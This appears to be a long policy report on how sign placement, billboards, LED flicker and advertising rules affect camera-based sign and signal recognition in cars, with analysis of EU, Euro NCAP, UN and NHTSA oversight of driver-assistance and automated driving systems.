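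A backplate with a reflective border addresses two problems that cameras have with signals. By day, the plate hides some of the bright sky or shop lighting directly behind the lamps. At night, the border can reflect headlights and show the signal's outline, which is hard to see when the housing is dark. At 100 metres, a 3-inch border is 2 pixels wide in the example camera and a 1-inch border is less than 1 pixel wide, so the wider border should help more at that range.

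The evidence on crashes comes from human drivers and is mixed. FHWA credits reflective borders on signal backplates with a 15% reduction in total crashes. MnDOT's *Improving Traffic Signal Visibility* (2024) reports no significant reduction at Minnesota intersections, either over time or compared with similar intersections without the borders. The researchers suggest that the state's signals were already highly visible. If so, bordered backplates are most worth buying where signals are hard to pick out, such as in front of lit shops. Neither result measures how well cameras detect signals, which could improve even where human drivers already see them well.

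### Electronic signs and LED refresh rates

The procedure should cover LED flicker, even though it isn't clutter, because spacing signs farther apart won't help if the flicker makes a panel appear blank in the camera image.

Most LED displays flicker because they control their brightness by switching their lamps on and off. AASHTO's *Machine Vision Interface with Light Emitting Diode (LED) Traffic Control Device Displays* (2020), a research proposal from the association of American state highway officials, gives a preliminary range of 60 to 240 cycles a second for existing devices. If a sign runs at 100 cycles a second and lights its lamps for a quarter of each cycle, the lamps are dark for 7.5 milliseconds out of every 10. A camera exposure of 1 millisecond then has a 65% chance of falling entirely within the dark period.

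More frames don't always help a camera catch a flickering sign while it is lit. If the sign flickers at exactly 60 cycles a second and the camera takes exactly 30 frames a second, every exposure begins at the same point in the cycle. A sign that looks dark in one frame can then look dark in the next.

A longer exposure would capture a whole cycle of a sign's flicker, but it blurs the image. The shutter has to stay open for 16.7 milliseconds at 60 cycles a second and 4.2 milliseconds at 240. At 100 km/h, the image of a sign 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side moves about 4 pixels in 16.7 milliseconds and 1 pixel in 4.2. A sign flickering at 1,000 cycles a second would complete a full cycle within a 1-millisecond exposure, so the camera would never record it as completely dark.

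Road authorities and car makers can both act, but slowly. AASHTO estimates that portable displays last 5 years and overhead ones up to 25, and that the typical American vehicle is about 12 years old. AASHTO proposed research to find a range of pulse rates that would suit both road authorities and car makers, but the project did not receive funding.

In a 2020 Austroads report for Australia and New Zealand, Chidambara Raj and colleagues propose readability criteria for electronic signs, covering flicker; colour, contrast and uniformity; and the form, shape and fonts of the display. A standards committee had already addressed some of the problems in its revisions of three Australian standards. Newer camera sensors can also reduce flicker, though at the time of the report the industry had not agreed how much reduction a car needs.

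The team recommended that agencies align purchasing specifications with the revised standards, match tests to those being developed for car cameras, and upgrade old signs where feasible, without asking them to replace their signs at once. Some signs may need only new firmware and others new hardware, at a cost of one million to tens of millions of dollars, depending on what each jurisdiction owns. Austroads' *Minimum Requirements for Traffic Signs, Traffic Signals and Line Markings* (2023) later reviewed the earlier advice and recommended changes only where it found clear agreement. An authority writing a specification today should therefore start from the current standards and use the 2020 criteria as a checklist.

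### Tie each sign and signal to its lane

Part 5 gives parallel roads with different speed limits as an example of where signs need a clear link to their road. Placing a sign farther from the other road can help make that link. Lazar and colleagues' first relevance rule accepted any sign within 5 metres of the nearest lane, so a service road's 50 km/h sign standing 4 metres from the main road would be treated as applying to the main road. The rule would reject the same sign on the far side of the service road, perhaps 10 metres away. Turning the sign is less useful, because it has to face service-road traffic travelling in the same direction as traffic on the main road.

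Signs that apply to one lane are clearest above that lane. The lettering on overhead signs was also easier to read in the Virginia images, and traffic is less likely to hide it.

Caltrans warns that driving systems may not recognise that a round green signal over a turn-only lane controls a permissive turn, in which drivers must give way to oncoming traffic. Part 5 recommends a flashing yellow arrow for such turns. The arrow makes clear which movement the signal controls, but a system needs several frames to recognise that it is flashing. An authority that installs one should check that cars don't read it as a steady yellow.

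Consistent mounting along a corridor probably helps because detectors do worse when objects appear in unusual surroundings. According to Part 5, overhead clearance, utility lines and existing supports can make uniform mounting hard to achieve. If a junction has to differ from its neighbours, it is worth testing separately.

### One approach with eight signs

A hypothetical road has two lanes in each direction and a median. Traffic approaches a signal-controlled junction at 100 km/h, and the limit drops to 80 km/h. There are eight signs in the last 300 metres before the junction.

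| Sign | Distance before stop line | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Road works warning from a finished job | 300 m | Remove |
| Warning of signals ahead | 220 m, on the same post as the 80 sign | Move to 280 m |
| 80 km/h limit | 220 m | Keep |
| Repeat of the 80 km/h limit | 160 m, same side of the road | Move to the median |
| Notice against littering | 160 m, beside the repeat | Remove |
| 50 km/h limit for a service road | 110 m, 4 m from the main road | Move to the far side of the service road |
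| Direction sign | 90 m | Keep |
| Turn-only lane sign | 50 m, at the roadside | Move above the turn lane |

The signal warning sign is moved because the 80 sign marks where the new limit legally begins. A car now passes the warning 60 metres before the 80 sign, so it receives the two messages 2.2 seconds apart instead of together. If the camera reads the warning from the same distance as before, it also does so 2.2 seconds sooner. The car gains extra time to slow down for the 80 limit only if separating the signs lets the camera read the 80 sign from further away.

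The order of the work matters because, if the old road works sign had stayed at 300 metres, the relocated warning would have stood only 20 metres beyond it, or 0.7 seconds of travel. The authority would have moved the crowding without reducing it.

Six signs remain, and five of them apply to the main road. Removing signs takes little more than a crew and a van, but an overhead lane sign may need a new support. An authority with a small budget could take down the two unnecessary signs, move the warning sign and the service road's sign, and wait to change the lane sign until it next rebuilds the junction.

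### Repeated signs as second chances

A repeated sign gives a car another chance to read a message it missed, which is an argument against removing signs. In the work zone recordings described earlier, a system read only 54% of speed limit signs but found at least one sign in nine out of ten clips. FHWA's 2013 report found that human drivers were also more likely to look when a sign was repeated. They looked at a single speed limit sign 25% of the time and at one or both of a closely spaced pair 43% of the time, which is almost exactly what two independent chances would give. However, the pair did not significantly improve their knowledge of the limit.

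How much a repeated sign helps a car depends on why the car missed the first one. If cars miss 5% of signs and each miss is independent, they miss both signs of a pair only 0.25% of the time. But suppose 3% of cars can't read that sign design at all, and passing traffic causes the other misses. Cars then miss both signs about 3% of the time, so the second sign prevents less than half of the misses.

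Passing traffic can also hide both signs. A car overtaking a 16-metre lorry at a speed 10 km/h higher takes 5.8 seconds to pass it and covers 160 metres in that time. At the example junction, the repeat stood only 60 metres after the first 80 sign, so one lorry could easily block both. Moving the repeat to the median prevents this, because a vehicle in the slow lane can't hide it there from a car in the fast lane.

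The objection therefore holds for signs that a car must obey, and an authority should keep at least one repeat of each, placed where an obstruction that hides the first sign would not also hide the repeat. The objection is weak for littering notices and expired warnings, because a car gains nothing from a second chance to read them.

### Check with a camera drive

Before making permanent changes, the authority can cover the unwanted signs and put up temporary ones in the proposed positions. It can then drive the approach with the existing and proposed layouts in random order, by day and by night. It should use cars from several makers, because the 17 models in the Croatian test differed so much. The logs should include each camera's output as well as what the dashboard displayed.

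The most useful result is the distance at which each car first reads each sign correctly. If the difference between paired runs has a standard deviation of 20 metres, about ten pairs are enough to detect an average gain of 20 metres. The drivers should also note each time a car adopts the service road's limit of 50.

Ten runs are too few to show that such an error has become rare. If no car adopts the wrong limit in ten independent passes, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. Manufacturers whose cars use the road every day could supply thousands of passes from their logs, and the authority can help them compare passes from before and after each sign change by publishing the dates of the changes.

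## Rules for advertising and other private displays near the road

A road authority can move its own signs, but it seldom controls what appears on the billboards behind them. Advertising rules partly address this problem. They were written for human drivers, so they limit confusion, glare and distraction as people experience them. Some of the rules also help cameras, and a few would help more with small changes.

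### The ban on confusing displays

The main international rule is Article 4 of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals. In the consolidated text (UNECE, 2006), member countries undertake to prohibit any board, notice, marking or device that "might be confused with signs or other traffic control devices", might make real signs less visible or effective, or might dazzle or distract road users in a way that harms safety. A separate clause forbids attaching unrelated material to a sign or its support.

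The wording leaves open who might be confused. The parts about dazzle and distraction mention road users, but the part about confusion doesn't, so a country could apply it to cameras without waiting for a new treaty. A court might still decide that the drafters meant only people.

The Convention binds governments, so a shop owner has to obey it only where national law puts it into effect. The United Nations' *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* page lists 75 parties. The United States, Australia and New Zealand are not among them, and the United Kingdom signed but never ratified. A set of amendments enters into force on 12 November 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendments to the 1968 Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, so anyone drafting a rule should check the current text. Chile and the Netherlands rejected the amendments, according to *Upcoming overhaul of the Vienna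 Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, a discussion among volunteer map makers.

New Zealand does not belong to the Convention but has similar bans. On state highways with limits up to 70 km/h, the *Transport Bylaw* of NZTA, the national transport agency, forbids private signs whose colours are likely to be confused with those of official signs. Beside faster rural highways, the agency's guidelines forbid election signs that imitate traffic signs or use reflective material. The ban on reflective material could also help cars with lidar tell posters from real signs.

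### Billboard control in the United States

American billboard law is based on the Highway Beautification Act of 1965, which Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assess Driver Distraction in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a study for the Texas transport department. States must control advertising that is within 660 feet (201 metres) of interstate and other primary highways and visible from them, or risk losing 10% of their federal highway money. Each state has an agreement with the federal government on the size, lighting and spacing of billboards in commercial and industrial areas.

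The Act hardly restricts signs that advertise a business on its own premises. This is a large gap for machine vision, because a restaurant's logo can cause a false detection just as a billboard can. Businesses' own digital signs can also be much brighter than digital billboards. At night, Pike's team measured white areas at up to 3,800 candelas per square metre on the businesses' signs, compared with 569 on the billboards.

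Most of the state agreements prohibit flashing, intermittent or moving lights. In 2007 FHWA advised that a digital billboard doesn't break this rule if it shows still images for a reasonably fixed time. Many states have since added their own limits, and Montana's are among the more detailed.

| Subject | Limit for digital billboards | State |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from an intersection | At least 500 feet (152 m) | Montana |
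| Distance from an interchange's entrance or exit lanes | At least 1,000 feet (305 m) | Montana |
| Distance from another permitted sign on the same side | At least 2,000 feet (610 m) | Montana |
| Added light | At most 0.3 foot-candles (3.2 lux) above the surroundings | Montana, Tennessee and others |
| Display time for each message | At least 8 seconds | Texas |
| Change of message | Within 2 seconds, across the whole face at once | Texas |

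Montana also forbids lighting that drivers are likely to mistake for a warning or danger signal. But enforcement is uneven. The Texas researchers saw billboards that changed in under 8 seconds, and they cite an earlier finding that some states with brightness limits have no device to measure it.

Display times differ between countries. OMA's *Digital Signage Policy* (2024), from Australia's outdoor advertising industry, favours 10 seconds. New Zealand's transport agency, Waka Kotahi, withdrew its guidance on digital billboards after feedback from the industry. According to its *Digital Billboard Guidance Review Note*, the agency will oppose unsafe applications case by case.

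Longer display times on electronic billboards reduce the number of image changes that catch a driver's eye, but they do little to prevent errors in camera-based sign recognition, because tracking software can register an image that resembles a sign or signal as a real one in well under a second.

The brightness limit has a similar weakness. It prevents glare, but it can't stop an advertisement from containing a bright red spot that looks like a signal. A billboard of 14 by 48 feet (4.3 by 14.6 metres) adds 0.3 foot-candles at 250 feet (76 metres), the measuring distance the industry recommends, when its face averages about 300 candelas per square metre. A red disc the size of a signal lamp covers only about a thousandth of that face, so even at 3,800 candelas per square metre it would use up 1.4% of the allowance.

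### What billboards do to human drivers

The Texas study, which ran from 2022 to 2024, looked at both crashes and eye movements. Pike and colleagues compared crashes before and after 220 digital signs were installed, using the opposite side of the highway as a control. They counted 5,103 crashes after installation, against an expected 5,239 without the signs. After a small statistical correction, the ratio of observed to expected crashes was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.06). For crashes involving distraction, it was 1.05 (0.88 to 1.21). The study found no significant effect, but its results don't rule out a rise of up to 21% in distraction crashes.

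The team also tracked the eyes of 84 drivers in four Texas cities without telling them that the study was about billboards. After adjusting for the signs' position, surroundings and other factors, the team found that the odds of a driver looking were 32% higher for a digital billboard than for a standard one. This result depends on the adjustment, because in the raw counts drivers looked at digital billboards on 24% of passes and at standard ones on 26%. The evidence for a difference in duration is stronger, with 12% of looks at digital billboards lasting more than two seconds, against 5% for standard ones.

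SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, reports that most studies find drivers take their eyes off the road more often near billboards, especially those with moving images or emotional content. On crash risk, it cites a review that judged only two of five studies to be of good enough quality. One of the two found a higher crash risk near digital billboards, and the other found no effect.

The American billboard industry says that billboards are not related to accidents. *Digital Traffic Safety*, a page from the Outdoor Advertising Association of America, cites accident records from several cities and a 2007 study in Cleveland that the industry's foundation commissioned from Virginia Tech. In that study, drivers didn't look towards digital billboards more often than towards other things, but they looked at them for longer than at static ones. The page also cites a 2013 federal study in which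 the longest fixation on a digital billboard was 1.34 seconds. This doesn't contradict the longer looks in Texas, because a fixation is a single pause of the eye and one look can include several.

The industry is right that nobody has shown a clear rise in crashes, but it goes too far when it treats this as proof that there is no effect. It also has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

None of these results applies to cameras, which stay pointed at the road. But distraction matters in cars with driver assistance, because the driver is supposed to catch the system's mistakes. If an advertisement holds the driver's gaze and also makes the car misread a sign, the driver is looking away when that happens.

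### Five options for machine vision

The costs in this table are rough judgements, since there are no published estimates for these uses.

| Option | Error it could reduce | Main cost | Who would enforce it | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on what cameras mistake for signs | False detections | New shop signs and logos | Road or planning authority | For human drivers, yes; for cameras, unclear |
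| Clear zones around signs and signals | Misses, and lights mistaken for signals | Lost advertising sites | Authority that issues billboard permits | For human drivers, yes |
| No pictures of signs in advertisements | False detections | New artwork | Advertisers, or the state where the law allows | As part of wider bans on imitation |
| Recognition check on artwork | False detections of signs, lights, vehicles and people | Software, and staff to hear appeals | Billboard operators | Unclear |
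| Register of billboards | False detections | Surveys and updates | Permit authority | States keep lists for permits; use in car maps is unclear |

A ban on displays that cameras mistake for traffic signs needs a test that gives the same result each time. For example, the law could cover any display that at least two of five reference systems identify as a traffic sign from 50 metres away. Such a ban is harder to justify for existing logos than for new displays, whose owners can change the design before they build anything. Tesla corrected its cars' misreading of Burger King signs with a software update, which must have cost far less than replacing the signs.

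Clear zones keep advertising away from the places where a car most needs to read a sign or signal. Pike and colleagues advise against advertising near traffic control devices and complex junctions, but they couldn't determine a minimum distance from their study, even for human drivers. Clear zones are much easier to apply to new billboards than to old ones. States must compensate owners when they remove some billboards that were legal when built, and they can't remove these unless the federal government's 75% share of the compensation is available.

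Leaving pictures of signs out of advertisements is the cheapest option. It would have prevented the repeated braking that Andy Weedman filmed in 2021, apparently caused by a stop sign on a school bus safety billboard. According to SWOV, a guideline from the Dutch standards body CROW already advises that advertising should not resemble traffic information. Public agencies could start with their own road safety posters, which are likely to include pictures of signs. An advertiser who needs to show a sign could show only half of it. The 17 cars in the Croatian test almost never read a sign with half its face covered, though the test didn't include stop signs.

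A recognition check would insert each new advertisement into photographs of the site taken from several distances, then run sign, signal and vehicle detectors on the edited images. The check suits digital billboards because their artwork is already a computer file. It would have to cover every frame, since researchers made a Tesla stop with an image that lasted half a second.

The number of detectors affects how many harmless advertisements the check rejects. Suppose it uses five, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless advertisements. If one flag is enough for rejection and the errors are independent, the check rejects 4.9% of them. Requiring two flags cuts this to 0.1%, but lets through artwork that fools only one make of car. Attackers could also use the check to test one design after another until they found one that fooled a detector. Operators should therefore limit the number of submissions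 and report only a pass or a fail, not scores.

Map makers could use a register to mark where each billboard stands, so that a car can give less weight to a stop sign that appears within the panel. The car would still need to measure the distance to the stop sign, or it might ignore a real one in front of the billboard. Texas already has much of the data, including each sign's coordinates, owner and highway, and in some cases which face is electronic. But Pike's team had no installation dates for the signs in cities that issue their own permits, and worked them out from old street-level photographs. A useful register would need those dates, plus each panel's size, height and direction, and it should include businesses' own large signs.

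### One digital billboard beside a junction

Suppose a straight road with a 60 km/h limit leads to a junction with traffic lights. The signal head is 4 metres to the right of the car's camera and 2.5 metres above it. An operator wants to put up a digital billboard, 14.6 metres wide and 4.3 metres high, on the far side of the junction, with its lower edge 3.5 metres above the camera. The table shows where on the approach the signal would appear directly in front of the billboard.

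| Billboard's distance beyond the signal | Near edge's distance from the camera's path | Stretch where the signal is in front of the billboard |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 8 m | From 60 m to 28 m before the signal |
| 152 m | 8 m | From 152 m to 72 m before the signal |
| 60 m | 20 m | None |

The first position is the worst. At a gentle deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 46 metres to stop, so it has to decide whether to brake while the advertisement is directly behind the lamps.

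Montana's limit of 500 feet would push the billboard back to the second position. The overlap would then last 4.8 seconds instead of 1.9, but it would end 26 metres before the car has to brake. Moving the billboard 12 metres sideways would remove the overlap. By the Texas model, the sideways move would also lower the odds of a driver looking at the billboard by about 17%. A clear zone for cameras should therefore depend on what is behind the signal in the camera's view, as well as on distance along the road.

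If a digital billboard behind a traffic signal can't be moved, the authority can fit the signal with a backplate, and the operator can keep red, yellow and green spots out of the part of the screen behind the signal's lamps. The operator should keep pictures of traffic signs out of the advertisements wherever the billboard stands, and the authority should enter the billboard in the register.

A digital billboard is also easy to test, because the operator can switch between normal advertisements and a plain grey screen in random order while test cars drive past. If the cars detect the traffic signal equally early with both, there is little reason to restrict the content further.

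### Objections

Without a measured error rate per billboard, an authority can't weigh the harm that a clear zone would prevent against the advertising income it would destroy. This is a serious objection to any costly rule. Authorities aren't collecting the data either. When Pike's team asked 22 state agencies whether they track incidents of distracted driving, particularly in connection with digital signs, none said yes. An authority can still justify a register or changes to its own posters, because these cost little and are easy to reverse.

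Software also changes faster than roads do, so a ban based on what today's cameras get wrong could outlast the fault by decades. Regulators could give such a ban an expiry date and renew it only if the cars then in use still fail the test. Rules about where displays can be placed should last longer, because even a better detector can't clearly distinguish a signal from a panel of the same colour behind it.

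Billboard owners can fairly ask why they should lose income because of a defect in someone else's product. This objection is strongest for ordinary logos, which people recognise easily, and weaker for a realistic picture of a stop sign, since many countries already forbid displays that might be confused with traffic signs.

### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment restricts American rules that depend on what a sign shows. Pike and colleagues trace the leading cases:

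- *Central Hudson* (1980): the Supreme Court allowed limits on lawful, truthful commercial speech if they directly advance a substantial public interest and are narrowly drawn.
- *Metromedia v. San Diego* (1981): the Court accepted traffic safety and appearance as substantial interests.
- *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015): a town had set different limits for political, ideological and directional signs. The Court held that rules based on the content of noncommercial signs must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test that few rules survive.
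- *City of Austin v. Reagan* (2022): the Court held that treating signs differently because of their location is not in itself a rule about content, even if an official has to read the sign to apply it.

In 2023, federal appeals courts relied on the Austin decision to uphold restrictions on digital billboards in Madison and in Austin itself.

Clear zones and brightness limits apply regardless of the message, so they should face the easier test. A ban on pictures of signs depends on what the advertisement shows. It might survive for commercial advertising under *Central Hudson*, but for political and other noncommercial messages it would probably face the much harder test from *Reed*. The best-documented case, the school bus billboard that apparently stopped Weedman's car, is one of the hardest to regulate because it carried a safety message. A compulsory recognition check has the same problem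 because it would reject some images and accept others. A voluntary industry code avoids most of this problem.

A city may also need more evidence to justify a rule that protects cameras rather than human drivers. In the Austin case, the appeals court called the link between billboards and traffic safety "too obvious to require empirical proof". But it quoted an earlier Supreme Court ruling that the evidence required depends on how new and how plausible the justification is. Preventing harm to machine vision is a new justification, so a city that relied on it would be wise to measure the harm first.

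## Vehicle approval and who must deal with clutter

Most billboards and shop signs near roads will stay, so cars have to read official signs among them. In the European Union, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. The approval tests could require cars to cope with clutter, but so far they hardly do. Neither the EU's test of speed limit reading nor Europe's main consumer test deliberately varies clutter, and the EU test does not score some of the signs that clutter affects most.

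### The EU tests of speed assistance

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) shows drivers the current speed limit and either warns them when they exceed it or holds the car's speed down. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which has applied since July 2022, sets out the tests for ISA and lists the signs each member state uses. Some of these signs show a number, while others, such as the sign at the edge of a town, only imply a limit.

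One test checks whether a car can read signs that are not on its map. A technical service (a testing body that works with the approval authority) chooses at least three different signs that show a speed limit as a number, including an electronic one, and decides where to put them. The car must display the right limit no later than 2 seconds after passing each sign. At 108 km/h, a car travels 60 metres in that time. A similar test uses at least three signs that imply a limit, but the car may rely on its map.

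The test conditions are easy. The signs must be undamaged and uncovered, the driver must have a clear view of each for at least a second, and there can be no blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. The testers must also avoid showing the system several signs at once, which rules out crowding by other signs and any doubt about which one applies. They don't have to put a billboard or a lookalike nearby. With only three signs to read, a system that misses 60% of such signs would still read all three about one time in sixteen.

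The third test is a 400 km drive on public roads. City streets, rural roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of it must be in darkness. To pass, the car must identify the correct speed limit for 90% of the total distance and 80% of the distance on each type of road. Such a drive will normally pass shopfronts, billboards and parked vans, but nobody measures or controls the amount of clutter. The manufacturer also has to agree to the route and could object to an unusually cluttered one, because the regulation forbids an "extreme route choice".

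### What 90% means on a route with 50 signs

The pass mark is a share of distance, so converting it into a number of signs requires an assumption about spacing. If 50 signs are evenly spaced along the 400 km and each changes the limit, a car that misses one shows the wrong limit for the next 8 km. It can be wrong for 40 km in all, so it can miss five signs and still pass.

Signs in towns are usually closer together. If 30 of the 50 signs are on 100 km of city streets and the other 20 are on the remaining 300 km, each missed sign counts as 3.3 km of error in the city and 15 km elsewhere. The car can then miss six signs in the city, which uses up its allowance there, and one elsewhere. It still passes after missing seven of the 50 signs, or 14%.

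A car could therefore pass even if it missed every sign near a billboard. If five of the evenly spaced signs stood in front of billboards, spread over the three types of road, the car could miss all five and pass by reading the other 45. A car could also pass by luck. If misses are independent, a car that misses 15% of signs in the long run will miss no more than five out of 50 on about 22% of drives.

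The score covers the camera and map together, and brief false detections hardly affect it. Ten false readings that each last 200 metres would lower the score by half a percentage point.

### Signs that do not count

The regulation leaves several kinds of sign out of the road score unless the manufacturer asks to include them:

- signs that leaves, parked vehicles or other objects partly hide
- signs placed so ambiguously that a normal driver new to the road would be unsure whether they apply
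- signs with ambiguous or conflicting information, for example about vehicle types or adjacent lanes

The technical service can also agree, case by case, to ignore a false detection if the sign that caused it was "very realistic or life-like". This seems to cover a speed limit printed on a billboard. The exclusions therefore leave much of the harm from occlusion, lookalikes and confusion over which signs are relevant out of the approval assessment, which still counts mainly crowding and weak contrast.

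A manufacturer can also ask for credit where the car does well at an excluded sign. Suppose excluded signs set the limit for 40 km of the route, and the car gets the limit right for 20 km of that. On the other 360 km it is right for 323 km, or 89.7%, so it fails. Adding only the 20 km it got right raises the score to 343/380, or 90.3%, and the car passes.

These allowances are reasonable for a driver aid. In its preamble to the regulation, the European Commission describes ISA as a best-effort system that doesn't have to interpret speed limits better than an average driver, and holds the driver responsible throughout. But passing the test would be poor evidence that a car could safely follow the limits it reads without a human checking them.

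The preamble also gives real numbered signs precedence over any other information in the vehicle. That suits road works, but it could make lookalikes more harmful if a maker lets any camera reading override the map without a check that the sign is real.

Clutter would be easiest to add to the track test, because the technical service already chooses and places the signs. It could repeat each pass with a poster, or a speed limit sign meant for a service road, beside the test sign. A few such pairs of passes would reveal a car that fails every time, but they couldn't establish an error rate.

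### Euro NCAP and ANCAP

Euro NCAP rates the safety of new cars for consumers, but a car can go on sale without a rating. According to What Car?'s *2026 car safety update*, Euro NCAP used to ask manufacturers how accurate their speed limit systems were and now measures this itself. In *Euro NCAP*, the European Transport Safety Council welcomes the change because intelligent speed assistance depends on reliable maps and cameras. The method is in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026).

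| | EU approval drive | Euro NCAP drive |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 400 km | At least 2,000 km, in three to five countries |
| City streets | At least 25% | 5–10% |
| Darkness | At least 15% | At least 10% |
| Required score by distance | 90%, and 80% on each type of road | Over 80% |
| Required score by event | None | Nominally over 80%, with a 10% allowance |
| Controlled clutter | No | No |

An event is a change in either the legal limit or the display, so a false reading counts as an error even if it lasts only a few seconds. Suppose a car reads all 50 signs on a 400 km route correctly but also makes ten false readings of 200 metres each. It scores 99.5% by distance but only 83% (50/60) by event, or 71% (50/70) if the ten changes back to the right limit also count as errors. Errors caused by lookalikes therefore show up much more clearly in the event score.

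The small share of city driving is a weakness because, if cities make up 10% of the route, a car could be wrong on every city street and still score 90% by distance. The EU drive at least has a separate pass mark for cities.

Euro NCAP has no list of excluded signs like the EU's. It gives extra points to cars that handle limits for particular lanes or vehicle types, but relies on the manufacturer's dossier for evidence that they do. In its protocol for trucks, Euro NCAP warns that the speed assistance test is not meant to provide statistically significant evidence. ANCAP, the equivalent programme in Australia and New Zealand, has aligned most of its tests with Euro NCAP's since 2018, so it could also adopt a clutter test if Europe introduced one.

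### UN rules for driver assistance and automated driving

The United Nations has separate rules for systems that do more than read speed limits. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, sets safety and performance requirements for Level 2 systems, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025).

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. One is a regulation for approving vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. The other is a global technical regulation that each country puts into effect through its own rulemaking (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

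Their adoption doesn't yet let manufacturers use them everywhere. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the approval regulation was expected to take effect about a month later. But on 30 July the United Nations (2026) was still notifying governments of the draft, which will bind only those that don't object or opt out. Guidance on interpreting both sets of rules was also a draft, due for discussion in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

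UN News reports that an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and comply with traffic rules. A car that stops on an open road for a stop sign on a billboard fails that standard, because a competent driver would drive on. The standard is stricter than the EU's approach to ISA, which can excuse a false detection if the lookalike is realistic enough.

The technical regulation relies on a safety case rather than a single pass mark. Sidley describes the safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer must also have a safety management system, test its vehicles in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor them after deployment.

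Under this approach, how clutter is treated probably depends on whether the manufacturer identifies it as a hazard and whether the authority asks about it. An authority could ask for matched-pair results with billboards and side-road signs, and ask why the operational design domain includes the most cluttered streets. The guidance would be a good place to recommend both. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

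### Control after sale in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own cars, and no federal agency approves them before sale, as Gear Live's *Tesla Said the Cybercab Is Legal. NHTSA Wants to See the Homework* (2026) explains. NHTSA investigates suspected defects after cars are on sale. It usually opens a preliminary evaluation and, if the concern persists, upgrades it to an engineering analysis. It followed these steps in investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, responds to reduced visibility. An investigation can lead to a recall, which for driving software often means an update.

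Another Tesla investigation is more relevant to signs and signals. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), it covers about 2.9 million vehicles and began in October 2025 with 58 reported incidents, including some in which cars ran red lights with Full Self-Driving on. Some complainants said the car displayed the wrong signal state. In December, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) that the investigation would assess whether the system can detect and respond to signals, signs and lane markings.

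Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla later took action. The repetition suggests that something about the site contributed, perhaps the signal layout or a map error, but NHTSA doesn't name a cause. In some of the crashes, the car had apparently stopped for the red light before driving into the junction, so it probably hadn't simply missed the signal.

Waymo's recall of June 2026 did involve signs and work-zone devices. Besides the six events at ramp closure signs in Phoenix, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco on 18 May. According to the filing with NHTSA, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The filing's field for the cause is blank, and clutter isn't mentioned. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the problem, and all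 the cars had new software by 29 June, 11 weeks after the first event.

A recall doesn't always solve the problem. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because some stopped for a school bus's flashing red lights and then drove on too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA began checking whether that fix had worked, because most of the incidents came after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

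NHTSA can open an investigation after a few reports. AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* describes one opened in October based on one complaint, three social media reports and some videos. But someone has to notice an error before reporting it, and a missed speed limit sign may go unnoticed.

### Should the car adapt, or the road?

The best argument for making manufacturers responsible is that they can correct a fault in every car of a model with one software update, while changing the roads would require action by thousands of separate authorities. Manufacturers also choose what to sell and where it may drive. ConnectEast, the Melbourne toll-road operator, took this side in the disagreement over its electronic signs. The EU regulation partly supports this position, since it requires ISA to work on any public road in the Union. Manufacturers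 also cannot count on the American manual's advice on automated vehicles, because it is not binding.

Others want road authorities to provide signs that machines can read. Austroads has called for changes to traffic signs, and car makers have complained to it about flicker. The European Commission encourages member states to place speed limit signs correctly, mark the start and end of speed zones, and add signs where junctions cause errors in intelligent speed assistance (ISA). Software can't read a sign hidden behind a tree. Cutting back the tree helps human drivers and every make of car, including cars that no longer get updates. The EU requires manufacturers to keep ISA reliable for 14 years, but they can charge for updates after seven.

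The EU's rule on ambiguous signs suggests a fair way to divide the work between road authorities and vehicle manufacturers. If an ordinary driver unfamiliar with the road would be unsure whether a sign applies, the authority should fix the sign. If that driver would have no doubt, as with a stop sign on a school bus poster, the manufacturer should fix the car.

Flicker doesn't fit this division because people can't see it, so both sides need to agree on a figure. The EU's sign catalogue specifies a refresh rate of at least 1,000 cycles a second for electronic signs, far above AASHTO's estimate for existing American devices. However, the regulation governs vehicle approval, so it probably can't force an authority to replace a sign with a lower refresh rate.

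### Operating limits and reports of problem sites

As a middle course, manufacturers could declare where their systems work and report the places where signs cause trouble. Waymo's restriction on freeway driving was in effect a temporary cut to its operational design domain. Such a restriction is useful only if the car can check whether it applies. A car can tell from its map that it is approaching a freeway, but a rule against driving near misleading billboards would be useless because a car misled by a billboard has failed to recognise it as misleading. ISA has a milder version of a declared restriction. When hidden or ambiguous signs leave the system without a speed limit, it must show the driver a special signal, and it must display a question mark beside any speed limit it assumes.

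Operating limits don't improve the road, so the road authority also needs to know about the problem. Fleet data can quickly reveal places where cars often miss signs. If cars normally miss 1% of signs and misses are independent, five or more misses in 20 passes of one sign would happen by chance at only about one sign in 730,000. If only one make of car fails at the site, its software is the likelier cause, but if most makes fail, the authority should inspect the sign and its surroundings.

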